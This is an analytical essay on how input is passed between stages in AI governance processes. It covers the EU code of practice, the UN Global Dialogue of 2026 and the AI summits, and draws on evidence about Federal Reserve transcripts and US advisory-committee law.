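In July 2024, the European Commission invited outsiders to help write a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it had the power to act on what they said. Two years later, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance with far less power to act. Both processes combined public comment, expert work and meetings that many participants could not attend, so both depended on which input was passed from one stage to the next.

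### Writing the EU code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to document them and to have a copyright policy. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act states these duties broadly and leaves much of the detail to the code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they are obeying the law, while other companies must show this another way.

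The Commission's AI Office opened with a call for participants and a public consultation, which drew about 430 responses. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the first plenary on 30 September 2024. Juha Heikkilä, a Commission adviser, later put the total at "more than 1000 stakeholders", as quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Participants joined four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical ways to reduce risks, and companies' internal governance. Independent experts appointed by the AI Office chaired the groups and wrote the text. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical measures.

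The chairs published drafts in November, December and March. After each draft, participants sent written comments and discussed the text in their working groups. They had two weeks to comment on the first draft. The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies whose models the code would cover. The chairs published the final text on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. The public had seen no new draft for four months.

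| Handover | Form | Who had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public to chairs | Answers to set questions | Nobody had to reply to individual respondents |
| Working groups to chairs | Written comments, remarks at meetings | The chairs explained the main changes in each draft, but not their decision on each comment |
| Model providers to chairs | Discussion in separate workshops | Nobody, in public |
| Chairs to Commission and member states | The final text | Both had to assess whether the code was adequate |
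| Commission to companies | A code open for signature | Each company could sign or refuse |

### Two provisions across the drafts

The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies with advanced models would have to assess. By the third draft, the chairs had moved it to a list of additional risks for companies to consider. Under the final text, companies must always assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they make the first judgement about which ones qualify.

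The legal argument for this change is reasonable, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while even a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate. Civil-society groups objected that the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. Companies had an obvious reason to want a shorter list, but so did safety specialists who wanted companies to concentrate on catastrophes. Outsiders can see that the text changed, but they can't tell whose argument led to the change.

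The provision on outside testing, by contrast, became stricter. The first draft called for independent assessment but let companies decide when it was appropriate. The third draft required it before release, with exceptions. Under the final text, a company can skip outside evaluation if its model is as safe as one that has already passed the process, or if it has searched openly for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could become a loophole, since the company runs the search. Even so, the final requirement is stricter than the first draft's, so the companies' access to the chairs did not get them everything they might have wanted.

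### The complaint about access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that large technology companies had privileged access. The companies met the chairs in separate workshops, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings where few people could speak. The two groups argued that this had helped the companies weaken the code.

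The AI Act gives some support to the workshops. Under it, the AI Office may invite providers to take part in drawing up codes, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Providers also had information the chairs needed, such as how long an evaluation takes and what they can measure before a model is finished. They would have been reluctant to discuss their unreleased models in front of 1,000 people, including competitors. The code was also voluntary, so it would have been useless if no provider signed it.

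These are good reasons to hold the workshops, but they don't justify keeping the companies' requests private. The chairs could have published a list of the changes that providers requested at each workshop, without company names or technical secrets, and invited replies before the next draft. Civil-rights groups could then have responded to the companies' argument for taking discrimination off the main list. The complaint is stronger on procedure than on results, because nobody can compare the final code with the one the chairs would have written without the workshops.

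By August 2025 more than 20 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. In Putnam's terms, providers took part at both levels of the game, since they helped shape the deal and then decided whether to accept it. Civil society groups only helped shape it and had no signature to withhold if they disliked the result.

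### The UN's mandate and consultations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, establishing the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) describes the Dialogue as the first universal forum with a General Assembly mandate in which governments and others can discuss AI governance together. Under that mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, participants are to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", and they don't write rules. The main product of a session is a summary by its two co-chairs, who in 2026 were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia.

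The co-chairs began consulting in January 2026, online and in regional meetings, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power and skills) first, while most other groups put safety first. Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent the largest share. The consultation reached more widely than the AI summits have, although its respondents were self-selected.

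The form asked respondents how to structure the Dialogue, but some answered after the structure had largely taken shape. Tim Davies of the non-profit Connected by Data, in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, noted that the UN had already published a draft agenda, so he kept to ideas that would fit it. *PNAI Submission* (2026), from the Internet Governance Forum's network on AI policy, asked the UN to keep the governments' high-level session inside a joint plenary with everyone else, but the UN put governments and other participants in separate plenary segments. The UN may have had good reasons, such as protocol or a shortage of time, but it did not have to explain them to respondents.

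A request made at an online hearing on 18 March fared better. Civil-society groups asked for a public repository of submissions and for summaries explaining how the comments had affected decisions (Hickock, 2026, *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue*). The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* site now has one page for all the written submissions and another for insights drawn from them, though the UN may have planned these pages anyway. In August, Aneja and Gupta found it still unclear how far the organisers would use the suggestions.

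### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the first morning's programme, reproduced in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Scientific Panel had an hour to present its report. Governments then had two hours and everyone else had one. After a break, the thematic sessions on AI's opportunities and on the divide between rich and poor countries ran at the same time, so a charity with one representative could attend only one of them.

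Guterres said the Dialogue gave every country a seat at the table, but there was not enough time for each to speak. If 170 countries had shared the two hours, each would have had about 42 seconds. Tammsaar acknowledged the criticism at a meeting the next day, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). At the same meeting, López said indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. The United States stayed away or took little part, which mattered because many of the largest AI developers are American.

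The number of participants is unclear. On the first day Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,000 participants from 170 countries (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Two days later he put the figures at 2,200 participants and over 100 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The figures may count different groups: people who registered, followed online or came to Geneva. Organisers who claim legitimacy from wide participation should say which groups they counted.

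The governments' statements differed on human rights. EJIL: Talk! found that the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries), Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human rights law. It found more agreement on access to AI technology, which is consistent with the consultation, where governments had put capacity-building first.

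The co-chairs nonetheless included human rights among four areas of "emerging convergence" in their summary. According to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, people must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system. Nearly any government can accept the word "consider", including one that left human rights out of its speech. Five civil-society coalitions had asked for more in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published three weeks after the meeting. They wanted the summary to acknowledge that international human rights law already applies to AI, and to name uses that states should ban or suspend, such as mass surveillance by face or fingerprint. The four areas include neither point.

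### How the Dialogue received the Panel's report

The Scientific Panel published its preliminary report five days before the Dialogue opened, and the United Nations expected over 30 of the panel's 40 members to travel to Geneva. Tammsaar credited the report with giving the discussion a shared basis of evidence. But five days is little time for a foreign ministry to read a long report, consult its specialists and clear a speech, so some delegates probably arrived with statements they would have made without the report.

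Delegates did not have to say which findings they accepted or how they would act on them, and the Panel could not ask them for a particular measure because it may not prescribe policy. This separation protects the scientists' independence, but someone still has to turn a finding like "current safeguards cannot keep up" into a question that governments must answer, such as whether they will require developers to report incidents.

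Civil-society groups used the report more visibly. The five coalitions cited its warning that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality, and asked for a working group on the authenticity of online content. They also used the doubts it raised about existing liability law to argue for international cooperation on who should pay for harm. Other groups criticised the report at the meeting on 8 July, where participants objected that it led with opportunities and neglected some kinds of bias, and some found its treatment of AI agents misleading. The Panel could answer such objections in its first full report, which CADE expects to inform the second Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

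### A proposed Citizens' Track

The public had no panel of its own in Geneva. A coalition that includes Connected by Data and the University of Sheffield wants to change that with a Citizens' Track, which would link public deliberation on AI around the world to the UN Dialogue and the AI summits. In 2024, Davies helped set out five possible designs, which he summarised in *OpenGovHub discussion*.

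| Design | Who deliberates | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative review | Regional panels held before an event, which send delegates | A scientific report or a summit |
| Global assembly | A core group drawn by lot, plus assemblies that communities organise themselves | Policy and public debate |
| Distributed dialogue | Local groups following a common framework | A global report, and local decisions |
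| Collective intelligence | Large numbers of people on digital platforms | Companies and policymakers |
| Commissioning body | Existing citizens' assemblies, which experts pay to take up AI questions | Whoever the commission is meant to inform |

A group drawn by lot can be described as resembling the world's population, which a self-organised village meeting can't, but the village meeting can reach people who have never used the internet and would not join an online panel. The commissioning body would probably be quick to start because it would use existing assemblies, though its experts would choose the questions.

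The coalition's proposal, published on 6 July, combines local assemblies with a link to global institutions. Davies (2026) calls these connections "docking points" in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. A docking point could be a chance to influence the agenda before a Dialogue, or a slot in the main programme. The consultation response had also suggested live video links, so that members of a local assembly could question experts in Geneva, and a standing mechanism to track what happened to the public's input and report back. Reporting back is the most valuable part, because without it the assemblies might never learn whether anyone had read their conclusions.

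Supporters say the evidence clearly shows that public participation can work on technical global questions and even break deadlock between states and companies. To support the proposal, they compiled a case book of more than 80 participatory exercises on AI, with over 200,000 participants (University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN*, 2026). The case book shows that such exercises are feasible in many countries. It is weaker evidence that they change decisions, because the coalition invited people to nominate examples, and organisers of failed exercises have little reason to nominate their own.

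The coalition's best example is a more modest process that Britain's Department for Education commissioned in 2025. Over six weeks, more than 1,000 students discussed generative AI in their classrooms, and according to Davies, their views led to changes in the government's standards for AI in schools. The department had asked for the students' views, wanted to hear them and could change the standards itself. Few of those conditions hold at the UN, where a citizens' assembly would address 193 governments that hadn't asked for its advice.

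The UN gave the proposal an official side event in July but did not adopt it. According to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), its supporters were still looking on 8 July for partners to create docking points in time for the next Dialogue. In late November, Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* still described a coalition working towards a track. Money is part of the difficulty. Davies wrote that a clear commitment from the Dialogue would help raise funds, but the UN may be reluctant to reserve time for assemblies that nobody has funded. The Swiss government could end this deadlock, since its foreign ministry helped pay for the early work and Switzerland will host the next AI summit in 2027.

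### New Delhi, February 2026

A smaller experiment took place in New Delhi during the week of the India AI Impact Summit. The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance at the National Law University Delhi held a closed-door forum on 16 February for academics, think tanks, civil society and other researchers. The next day they held a wider meeting that also included people from industry, government and international organisations. It drew about 500 participants and 120 speakers, according to *Multistakeholderism in AI Governance* (Sarkar, 2026).

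This order benefits groups with less power. A charity from Kenya and a university from Brazil could compare views in private, find out where they disagreed and decide what to press for before they met a company's vice-president. If they had met her first, she might have set the agenda. But agreeing on a position in a closed preparatory meeting can also make people less willing to listen the next day, which is another form of posturing.

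The organisers drew on both days when they addressed the UN's hearing in March. Hickock and three colleagues recommended "mingled tracks" in which governments, companies and civil society would discuss issues together instead of giving speeches on separate panels. However, their submission treats the two days as one programme, so a reader can't tell which recommendations came from the closed forum or whether anybody on the second day opposed them. The organisers could have published a one-page note between the meetings, listing the questions that the first group wanted the second to discuss.

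The UN didn't visibly take up this idea. After Geneva, the five coalitions complained that direct engagement between governments and others had been limited, and participants at the 8 July meeting described some consultations as "more monologue than dialogue".

### Devices for the handover

That July meeting shows how organisers can pass on what people say in private. Its 180 participants included 70 from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. At one session they split into four groups under the Chatham House Rule, and the organisers published a summary of each discussion without naming the speakers. The summaries contain franker criticism of the UN than a charity might make under its own name if it hoped to speak the following year.

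A summary without names also makes claims harder to judge. One passage reports that leading AI laboratories "often welcome external pressure to justify internal change", which would be useful inside information from a laboratory employee but a guess from a campaigner. Organisers could agree with participants beforehand to print the type of organisation behind important claims, since "an industry participant" would not identify one person among 17. They could also report roughly how many people shared a view, instead of writing "some".

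Publishing reasons for rejecting comments would have helped in both the EU and UN processes. Most of the work involved is necessary anyway if someone is going to read the submissions properly, although workload is the usual objection. At 20 minutes each, one official would need 500 hours, or about three months, to read and sort the UN's 1,500 submissions. The organisers could then answer each distinct proposal once, however many people had made it. For example, a paragraph on why governments had their own plenary would have answered the Internet Governance Forum's network and everyone else who had asked for a joint one.

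People who take part in two formats can convey what a written summary leaves out, such as how firmly a group holds a view. Bengio brought knowledge of the international evidence to the EU code, and Panel members in Geneva could correct a minister who misread their report. People in these dual roles also bring their blind spots, and they are useful only while they hold those roles. The co-chairs heard civil society's concerns on 8 July, but new co-chairs will run the 2027 Dialogue and will know those concerns only from the written record unless someone briefs them. Including one outgoing co-chair in the new team for a few months would be an easy remedy.

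A fixed order of meetings determines who can respond to whom. The EU's chairs repeated a cycle of draft, comment and revision, so participants who lost an argument in November could try again in January. This ended after March, when the public had no further draft to comment on. In Geneva, governments gave their main speeches before other participants gave theirs, and much of civil society's detailed discussion took place the day after the Dialogue ended, when it could influence only the summary and the next session.

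The UN could improve the order of steps for 2027 by publishing the Panel's full report in February, three months before governments meet. Citizens' assemblies and companies could respond in March, and the co-chairs could send governments a short list of questions in April to answer in New York. The report would be three months old by the time of the meeting, so the Panel would need to bring a short update.

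## Rules on open meetings, records and advisory bodies

The UN's co-chairs could improve the order of steps for 2027 without any legislature's approval. National governments often have less freedom, because some have laws on advisory meetings. These laws formalise discussions that would otherwise depend on the convener's habits. Formalisation consists of several separate steps, and an organiser can take one without the others.

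### The steps of formalisation

A ministry official might have lunch every month with safety engineers from four AI developers. Nobody takes notes, and the official uses what she hears as she likes. The ministry could turn these lunches into a standing committee in five steps.

| Step | What it tends to improve | What it tends to cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Influence, because the advice has a purpose and a recipient | Freedom to pursue an unexpected problem |
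| Membership rules | Range of views, and legitimacy | Trust among members, and speed |
| Records | Accountability and preparation | Candour, and willingness to change one's mind |
| Voting or consensus rule | A clear result | Precision under consensus, the losers' support under majority voting |
| Duty to respond | Influence and accountability | Officials' time, and their willingness to ask open questions |

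The steps also affect one another. If the ministry adds eight members to represent charities, unions and smaller companies, the committee will find it much harder to meet a rule requiring consensus. If each member independently has a 10 percent chance of objecting to a recommendation, a committee of four will agree unanimously 66 percent of the time, but a committee of twelve only 28 percent of the time. The committee can respond by writing vaguer recommendations or by voting.

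Votes are a poor guide to how much committee members disagree. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) compared what its members said in meetings between 1989 and 1997 with how they voted. In figures she later corrected, voting members spoke against the chairman's interest-rate proposal 11.8 percent of the time, but only 7.5 percent of official votes were dissents. Members without a vote that year spoke against it 19.3 percent of the time. Meade suggests that members may have thought many public dissents would weaken the institution, or wanted to support the chairman because he had to defend the decision in Congress. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) attributes the committee's public unity to the chair's unusual power over a group that often disagrees.

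Only the last step mainly binds the official rather than the members. It gives a committee influence even if none of its members can vote on the final policy. But officials can comply with it without changing anything, as American agencies do when they cite a comment only to reject it. Officials may also ask narrower questions so that they have less to answer.

### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

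The best causal evidence on records comes from the same committee, because its rules on records changed suddenly while most of its other rules stayed the same. When every seat is filled, the committee consists of seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. All 19 take part in the discussion, but only 12 vote at a time.

Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes. Members thought the staff erased the tapes afterwards, but in October 1993 they learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. According to the Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability*, the pressure for more openness came from Representative Henry Gonzalez, a long-standing critic of the Federal Reserve, and from a series of apparent leaks to the press. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years,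 and members expected new ones to be published on the same schedule.

Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test his prediction because they now had a full record of what members said when they believed no outsider would read it.

Meade and Stasavage (2008) were the first to do so, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*. In their model, members want to make the right decision but also to look competent, so they may keep quiet if outsiders will eventually read their remarks. To test the model, they coded whether each member spoke for or against Greenspan's proposal in meetings from 1989 to 1997. Disagreement was fairly easy to identify because Greenspan presented his proposal first and the others then responded.

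After 1993, members were less likely to speak against him, even when Meade and Stasavage allowed for the state of the economy and the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts. The committee had always published its votes, so the transcripts shouldn't have affected them, and in the statistical model they didn't. Members also became less likely to argue against a proposal and then vote for it. An earlier version of the study, *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2004), found the same reluctance to disagree about the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next.

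Anything else that changed around 1993 could also have affected the discussion, which weakens this design. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) therefore compares newcomers with veterans in the same meetings. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from what outsiders think of them, because a veteran's reputation is largely settled. If concern for reputation explains the change, newcomers should have changed more than veterans.

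Their main equation was, in simplified form:

y = a + d + ηE + φ(T × E)

Here y is a measure of how a member spoke, such as how many numbers she used. Her usual level is a, and d covers anything that affected everybody at that meeting, such as a recession. E is her years of experience in the Federal Reserve, and η is the ordinary effect of experience. T is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before, so φ shows how the effect of experience changed once members expected publication. For numbers used in the discussion of the economy, φ was −0.21. This means that the count for a member with 20 more years of experience than a newcomer fell by about four numbers per meeting relative to the newcomer's. The average member had previously used about eight.

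Hansen and colleagues analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members gave their views of the economy, which they had prepared over several weeks. In the second, they reacted to Greenspan's proposal. The researchers counted the words, questions and statements in both parts. They also used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to appear together, to measure which subjects each member covered. Their main sample was the 19 people on the committee when the news broke, over the four years before and after.

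| Change after 1993 | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used, all members | +53% | +45% |
| Statements, all members | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions, all members | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers used, newcomers relative to veterans | +48% | +78% |
| Statements, newcomers relative to veterans | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions, newcomers relative to veterans | No clear change | −52% |

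Relative to veterans, newcomers brought more data to the economic discussion than before and covered a wider range of subjects, as one would expect if they had prepared more carefully. In the policy discussion they also used more numbers, but spoke up less often, asked fewer questions and kept to fewer subjects. Their language also became less like that of people who disagreed with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues concluded that publication led to both better preparation and more conformity. When they repeated the analysis as if the rule had changed in October 1990, they found almost none of these effects.

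Hansen and colleagues then tried to work out whether the gain from preparation was larger than the loss from conformity. They counted a member as influential if colleagues later took up the subjects she had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially on Greenspan, so they think the gain was probably at least as large as the loss. This is their least secure result, because a newcomer who guessed what Greenspan wanted to talk about would also look influential on this measure.

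The two studies' findings on dissent are less similar than their conclusions suggest. Hansen and colleagues found no clear change in dissenting language across the whole committee, only a difference between newcomers and veterans. When they used Meade and Stasavage's measure of voiced disagreement in their equation, the result pointed in the same direction but was too uncertain to count as a finding. Their method also leaves out any change that affected all members equally, so it can't show how much more cautious the whole committee became.

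Neither study shows whether interest-rate decisions got better or worse. The loss of back-and-forth probably did some damage, since members learn from one another during a meeting, as *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes* (Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran, 2025) found in the same transcripts. But colleagues can also learn more from a member who arrives with better data.

### Whether the argument moved elsewhere

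Members who become quieter in a recorded meeting may have already argued in private. *Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models experts who want to look competent and hide their disagreements because the public takes agreement as a sign of competence. If the official meeting goes on the record, they meet privately first and then present a united front. In the model, the public is no better informed as a result if everyone attends the private meeting. If some members are absent, the public learns a little about how attendees and absentees differ, but those who attend settle their position without hearing what the others know.

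The governors could easily hold such meetings because they worked in the same buildings, while the regional presidents were spread across the country. Swank and colleagues used Meade's data to count disagreements among voting members. The presidents' figures below are the totals minus the governors' figures.

| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors who spoke against the proposal | 17 | 5 | −71% |
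| Presidents who spoke against the proposal | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Governors who voted against it | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| Presidents who voted against it | 19 | 11 | −42% |

The governors' open disagreement fell much further, which fits the theory. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, wrote that Greenspan visited the governors one by one before meetings to explain which way he was leaning. Later Greenspan used the governors' own meeting the day before, which the presidents did not attend. Meyer remembered that meeting as a much more genuine exchange of ideas.

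This evidence is suggestive at best. Meyer arrived three years after the change, so he couldn't compare the visits with what had happened before. New governors also joined during the period. Transcripts alone can't easily explain the fall in dissenting votes, because votes had been public all along. Something else may have made the committee more harmonious, which could also explain some of the fall in spoken disagreement. Swank and colleagues did check whether the decisions had become easier and found the opposite, since the committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one.

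Private meetings don't fully explain the results either, because the results became stronger when Hansen and colleagues looked only at the regional presidents, who had fewer chances to talk to Greenspan beforehand.

### What this means for AI discussions

The Federal Reserve already published votes and short minutes without names before 1993, so the studies measure the effect of adding a full transcript that shows who said what. An organiser can't cite them as a reason to withhold an anonymous summary, which resembles what the committee published when its members spoke most freely.

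People at AI meetings also have different reasons to be careful. FOMC members worry about looking ignorant, but an engineer from an AI company has to worry about her employer, its competitors and lawyers who might quote her in court. A transcript would probably silence her more than it silenced central bankers. It might also do more good by giving companies a reason to check their safety claims before putting them on the record, though nobody has measured either effect.

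The five-year delay would be too long for AI. The record of a discussion held in 2026 would become public in 2031, when the models discussed would be obsolete and many of the officials would have moved on. It would make more sense to release each part of the record when the reason for keeping it secret ends.

The difference between the two parts of the FOMC's meetings suggests a compromise. An AI committee could publish its members' prepared assessments under their names and keep the discussion that follows anonymous. Members would then have a reason to prepare, and could still ask naive questions or change their minds without embarrassment. Newcomers would benefit most. However, members could still agree on their assessments in private beforehand.

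### The two American statutes

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) regulates groups that give collective advice to the president or federal agencies and include at least one person from outside the federal government. It requires three of the five steps: a mandate, membership rules and records. Each committee needs a charter that states its purpose and lapses after two years unless the government renews it or Congress has provided otherwise. Its membership must be fairly balanced in points of view. The committee must announce its meetings, normally open them to the public, keep detailed minutes and make its papers available. A federal official approves the agenda and attends every meeting.

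FACA doesn't require the agency to follow the committee's advice and imposes no general duty to explain why it didn't, so a committee can meet every requirement in the Act and still have no effect.

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 covers decision-makers rather than advisers. It applies to agencies led by a group of people, most of whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, such as the Federal Trade Commission. The public may observe any meeting where enough members to make a decision discuss official business, unless one of ten exemptions applies, including those for national security and trade secrets. A majority of the members must vote to close a meeting, and the agency must normally keep a transcript or recording of it.

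Both laws have obvious loopholes. In a full five-member commission that needs three members to act, two commissioners can talk in private. The chair can visit four colleagues in turn and learn what all of them think without holding a "meeting". Greenspan's visits followed this pattern. The FOMC isn't bound by the Sunshine Act, but its policy is to act broadly in line with the Act while keeping its meetings closed. FACA exempts the Federal Reserve by name.

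Staff can also hold discussions on commissioners' behalf. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded in 1984 that the Sunshine Act had made decision-making less collegial in at least some agencies, with commissioners working more in isolation. This evidence is weaker than the Federal Reserve studies because it came partly from commissioners, who had their own reasons to want looser rules, and agencies had no hidden tapes to check their accounts against.

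Under FACA, the usual way to meet in private is through a subgroup. The government's regulations generally exempt a subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee, so a few members can draft a recommendation in private and the whole committee can approve it in public. Another way is for officials to consult companies without giving them a vote. Critics said that lobbyists had effectively been members of the energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, but in 2005 a federal appeals court held that outsiders who attend meetings don't bring a group of officials under the Act unless they have a vote or a veto.

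### AI advisory bodies in the United States

FACA's coverage of AI bodies has depended on who set them up, who belonged to them and, in one case, a lawsuit.

| Body | Position under FACA | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI | Covered, after a court ruling in 2020 | Finished its work in 2021 |
| National AI Advisory Committee | Covered from the start | Held public meetings from 2022 |
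| TRAINS Taskforce on testing AI for national-security risks | Outside the Act, because its members were federal agencies | Commerce Department announced it in November 2024 |
| Senate AI Insight Forums | Outside the Act, which doesn't cover groups advising Congress | Ended in December 2023 |

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission worked largely in private until the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. In June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), and it then opened its full meetings to the public. By then it had been working for more than a year, and its members had settled much of the agenda.

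A government can stop an advisory body's work even when the body has formal status. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including the AI Safety and Security Board. President Biden had called for the board in an executive order, and its members had included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A president can't abolish a committee on his own if Congress created it, but he can leave its seats empty.

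The private meeting of 4 August 2026 on reviewing new models probably falls outside FACA, at least if the companies attended to agree on terms rather than to give the government collective advice. This is strange, because a balanced committee that only recommended thresholds for the reviews would have to keep minutes and normally admit the public, while a few companies could settle their own obligations with officials privately.

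### The EU's forum and panel

The EU's AI Act creates separate bodies for people who represent interests and people chosen for their scientific knowledge. Article 67 creates an advisory forum for stakeholders, and Article 68 provides for a scientific panel of independent experts.

| | Advisory forum | Scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia, plus EU agencies and standards bodies | Experts independent of AI developers |
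| Who chooses them | The Commission, with a duty to balance commercial and non-commercial interests | The Commission, on the basis of expertise |
| Whom they advise | The Commission and the board of member states | The AI Office and national authorities |
| Special power | None | It can issue a formal alert about a general-purpose model |
| Published record | An annual report | Members' declarations of interests |

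Separating the forum from the panel lets a company's representative on the forum argue openly for the company, without scientists on the panel having to bargain with her. In the code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, the same independent chairs had to judge the evidence and find wording that companies would sign.

The panel's most important power is issuing alerts. If it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a reasoned warning. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model itself, but the Act doesn't require it to investigate. Still, a formal alert is harder to ignore than a remark at a conference, and having ignored one would embarrass the Commission if the model later caused an accident.

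The forum has less power than the panel. It must meet at least twice a year and can write opinions when the Commission or the board asks for them, but neither has to explain why it rejects one. A charity on the forum that hears about a dangerous model can't issue an alert, so it would have to persuade the panel or write to the AI Office like anyone else. The Commission could reduce this problem without new legislation by letting the forum put questions to the panel and publishing the answers.

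The fact that a body exists in law is little evidence of how well it works. More useful evidence would be how often the Commission asks the forum for an opinion before a draft is finished, how many alerts the panel issues, and how the AI Office responds to them. The panel might issue no alerts because the models are safe, or because it lacks the information to notice a dangerous one. The Commission should therefore publish how many concerns the panel considered as well as how many became alerts.

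### Scoring public participation

Several organisations rate governments on how they involve the public. The OECD scores its members' consultation on new rules from 0 to 4, giving equal weight to how consistently they consult, their methods, their transparency and their oversight of quality. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research group, rates countries' AI policies and asks whether each country has a process for meaningful public participation.

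These ratings are useful for finding governments that do nothing. If a country has no way for the public to comment on AI policy, its citizens can learn this from a low score and compare it with a neighbour's score. They can also check a government's progress from year to year.

Formal arrangements are easier to observe than influence. The White House's consultation on the AI Action Plan would meet every criterion on a checklist that covered only open comment, a deadline and published responses, even though the plan left out copyright. The classroom discussions of AI among British students would score lower because they weren't open to everyone, yet the students' views reportedly changed the government's standards.

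A broader rating of AI governance has the same difficulty. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses public information to assess 24 countries on 22 indicators. It finds most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. This pattern is plausible because founding an office is easier than making it work. But the assessment could underrate a country that handles incidents well through a confidential channel, or overrate one with an impressive website that nobody uses. The World Internet Conference sensibly warns readers not to treat the results as a ranking.

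Scoring influence directly would create other problems. If a government earned points whenever a draft changed after consultation, it could put an obvious mistake in the draft and then remove it. A rule that one large company had rewritten would also get a high score, so the rating would reward regulatory capture. Raters would need to know who asked for each change. They would also need to judge whether the reasons were good, which can't be done with a checklist.

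As a modest improvement, a rater could pick 20 distinct proposals from a consultation, including some from people without lobbyists, and check whether the government published an answer to each. Readers would learn more from knowing that it answered 15 of them with specific reasons than from knowing how many comments it received. The rater should choose the proposals after the consultation closes, so that officials can't prepare good answers to just those 20.

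## Formalising international AI forums

Raters can check a national consultation against written rules, but the best-known international meetings on AI have very few such rules. Governments have held four AI summits since 2023 without a charter or fixed membership. The United States and China restarted their official talks in 2026 based on a few sentences, which each government published separately.

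### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Each host has largely chosen its own summit's guests, agenda and format. Britain limited the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 to the safety of the most advanced AI and invited 27 countries and the EU. Ministers from all of them met on the first day, and a smaller group of leaders met on the second. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit of May 2024 and kept the same guests and format, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). France widened the guest list and the agenda for Paris in February 2025, and India kept both broad in New Delhi a year later.

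| Summit | Invitations | Agenda | Civil society | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 27 countries and the EU, plus leading companies | Safety of advanced AI | Few seats | A declaration on AI risks; plans for the International AI Safety Report |
| Seoul, 2024 | The same governments | Safety, with some attention to benefits | Few seats | Companies' promises to publish safety frameworks |
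| Paris, 2025 | More than 90 countries expected | Work, culture, innovation and the public interest, as well as safety | Open working groups and affiliated events | A broad statement, which the United States and Britain did not sign |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Broad, as in Paris | Development and access, with safety as the subject of one of seven working groups | Many events alongside the summit | A general declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed |

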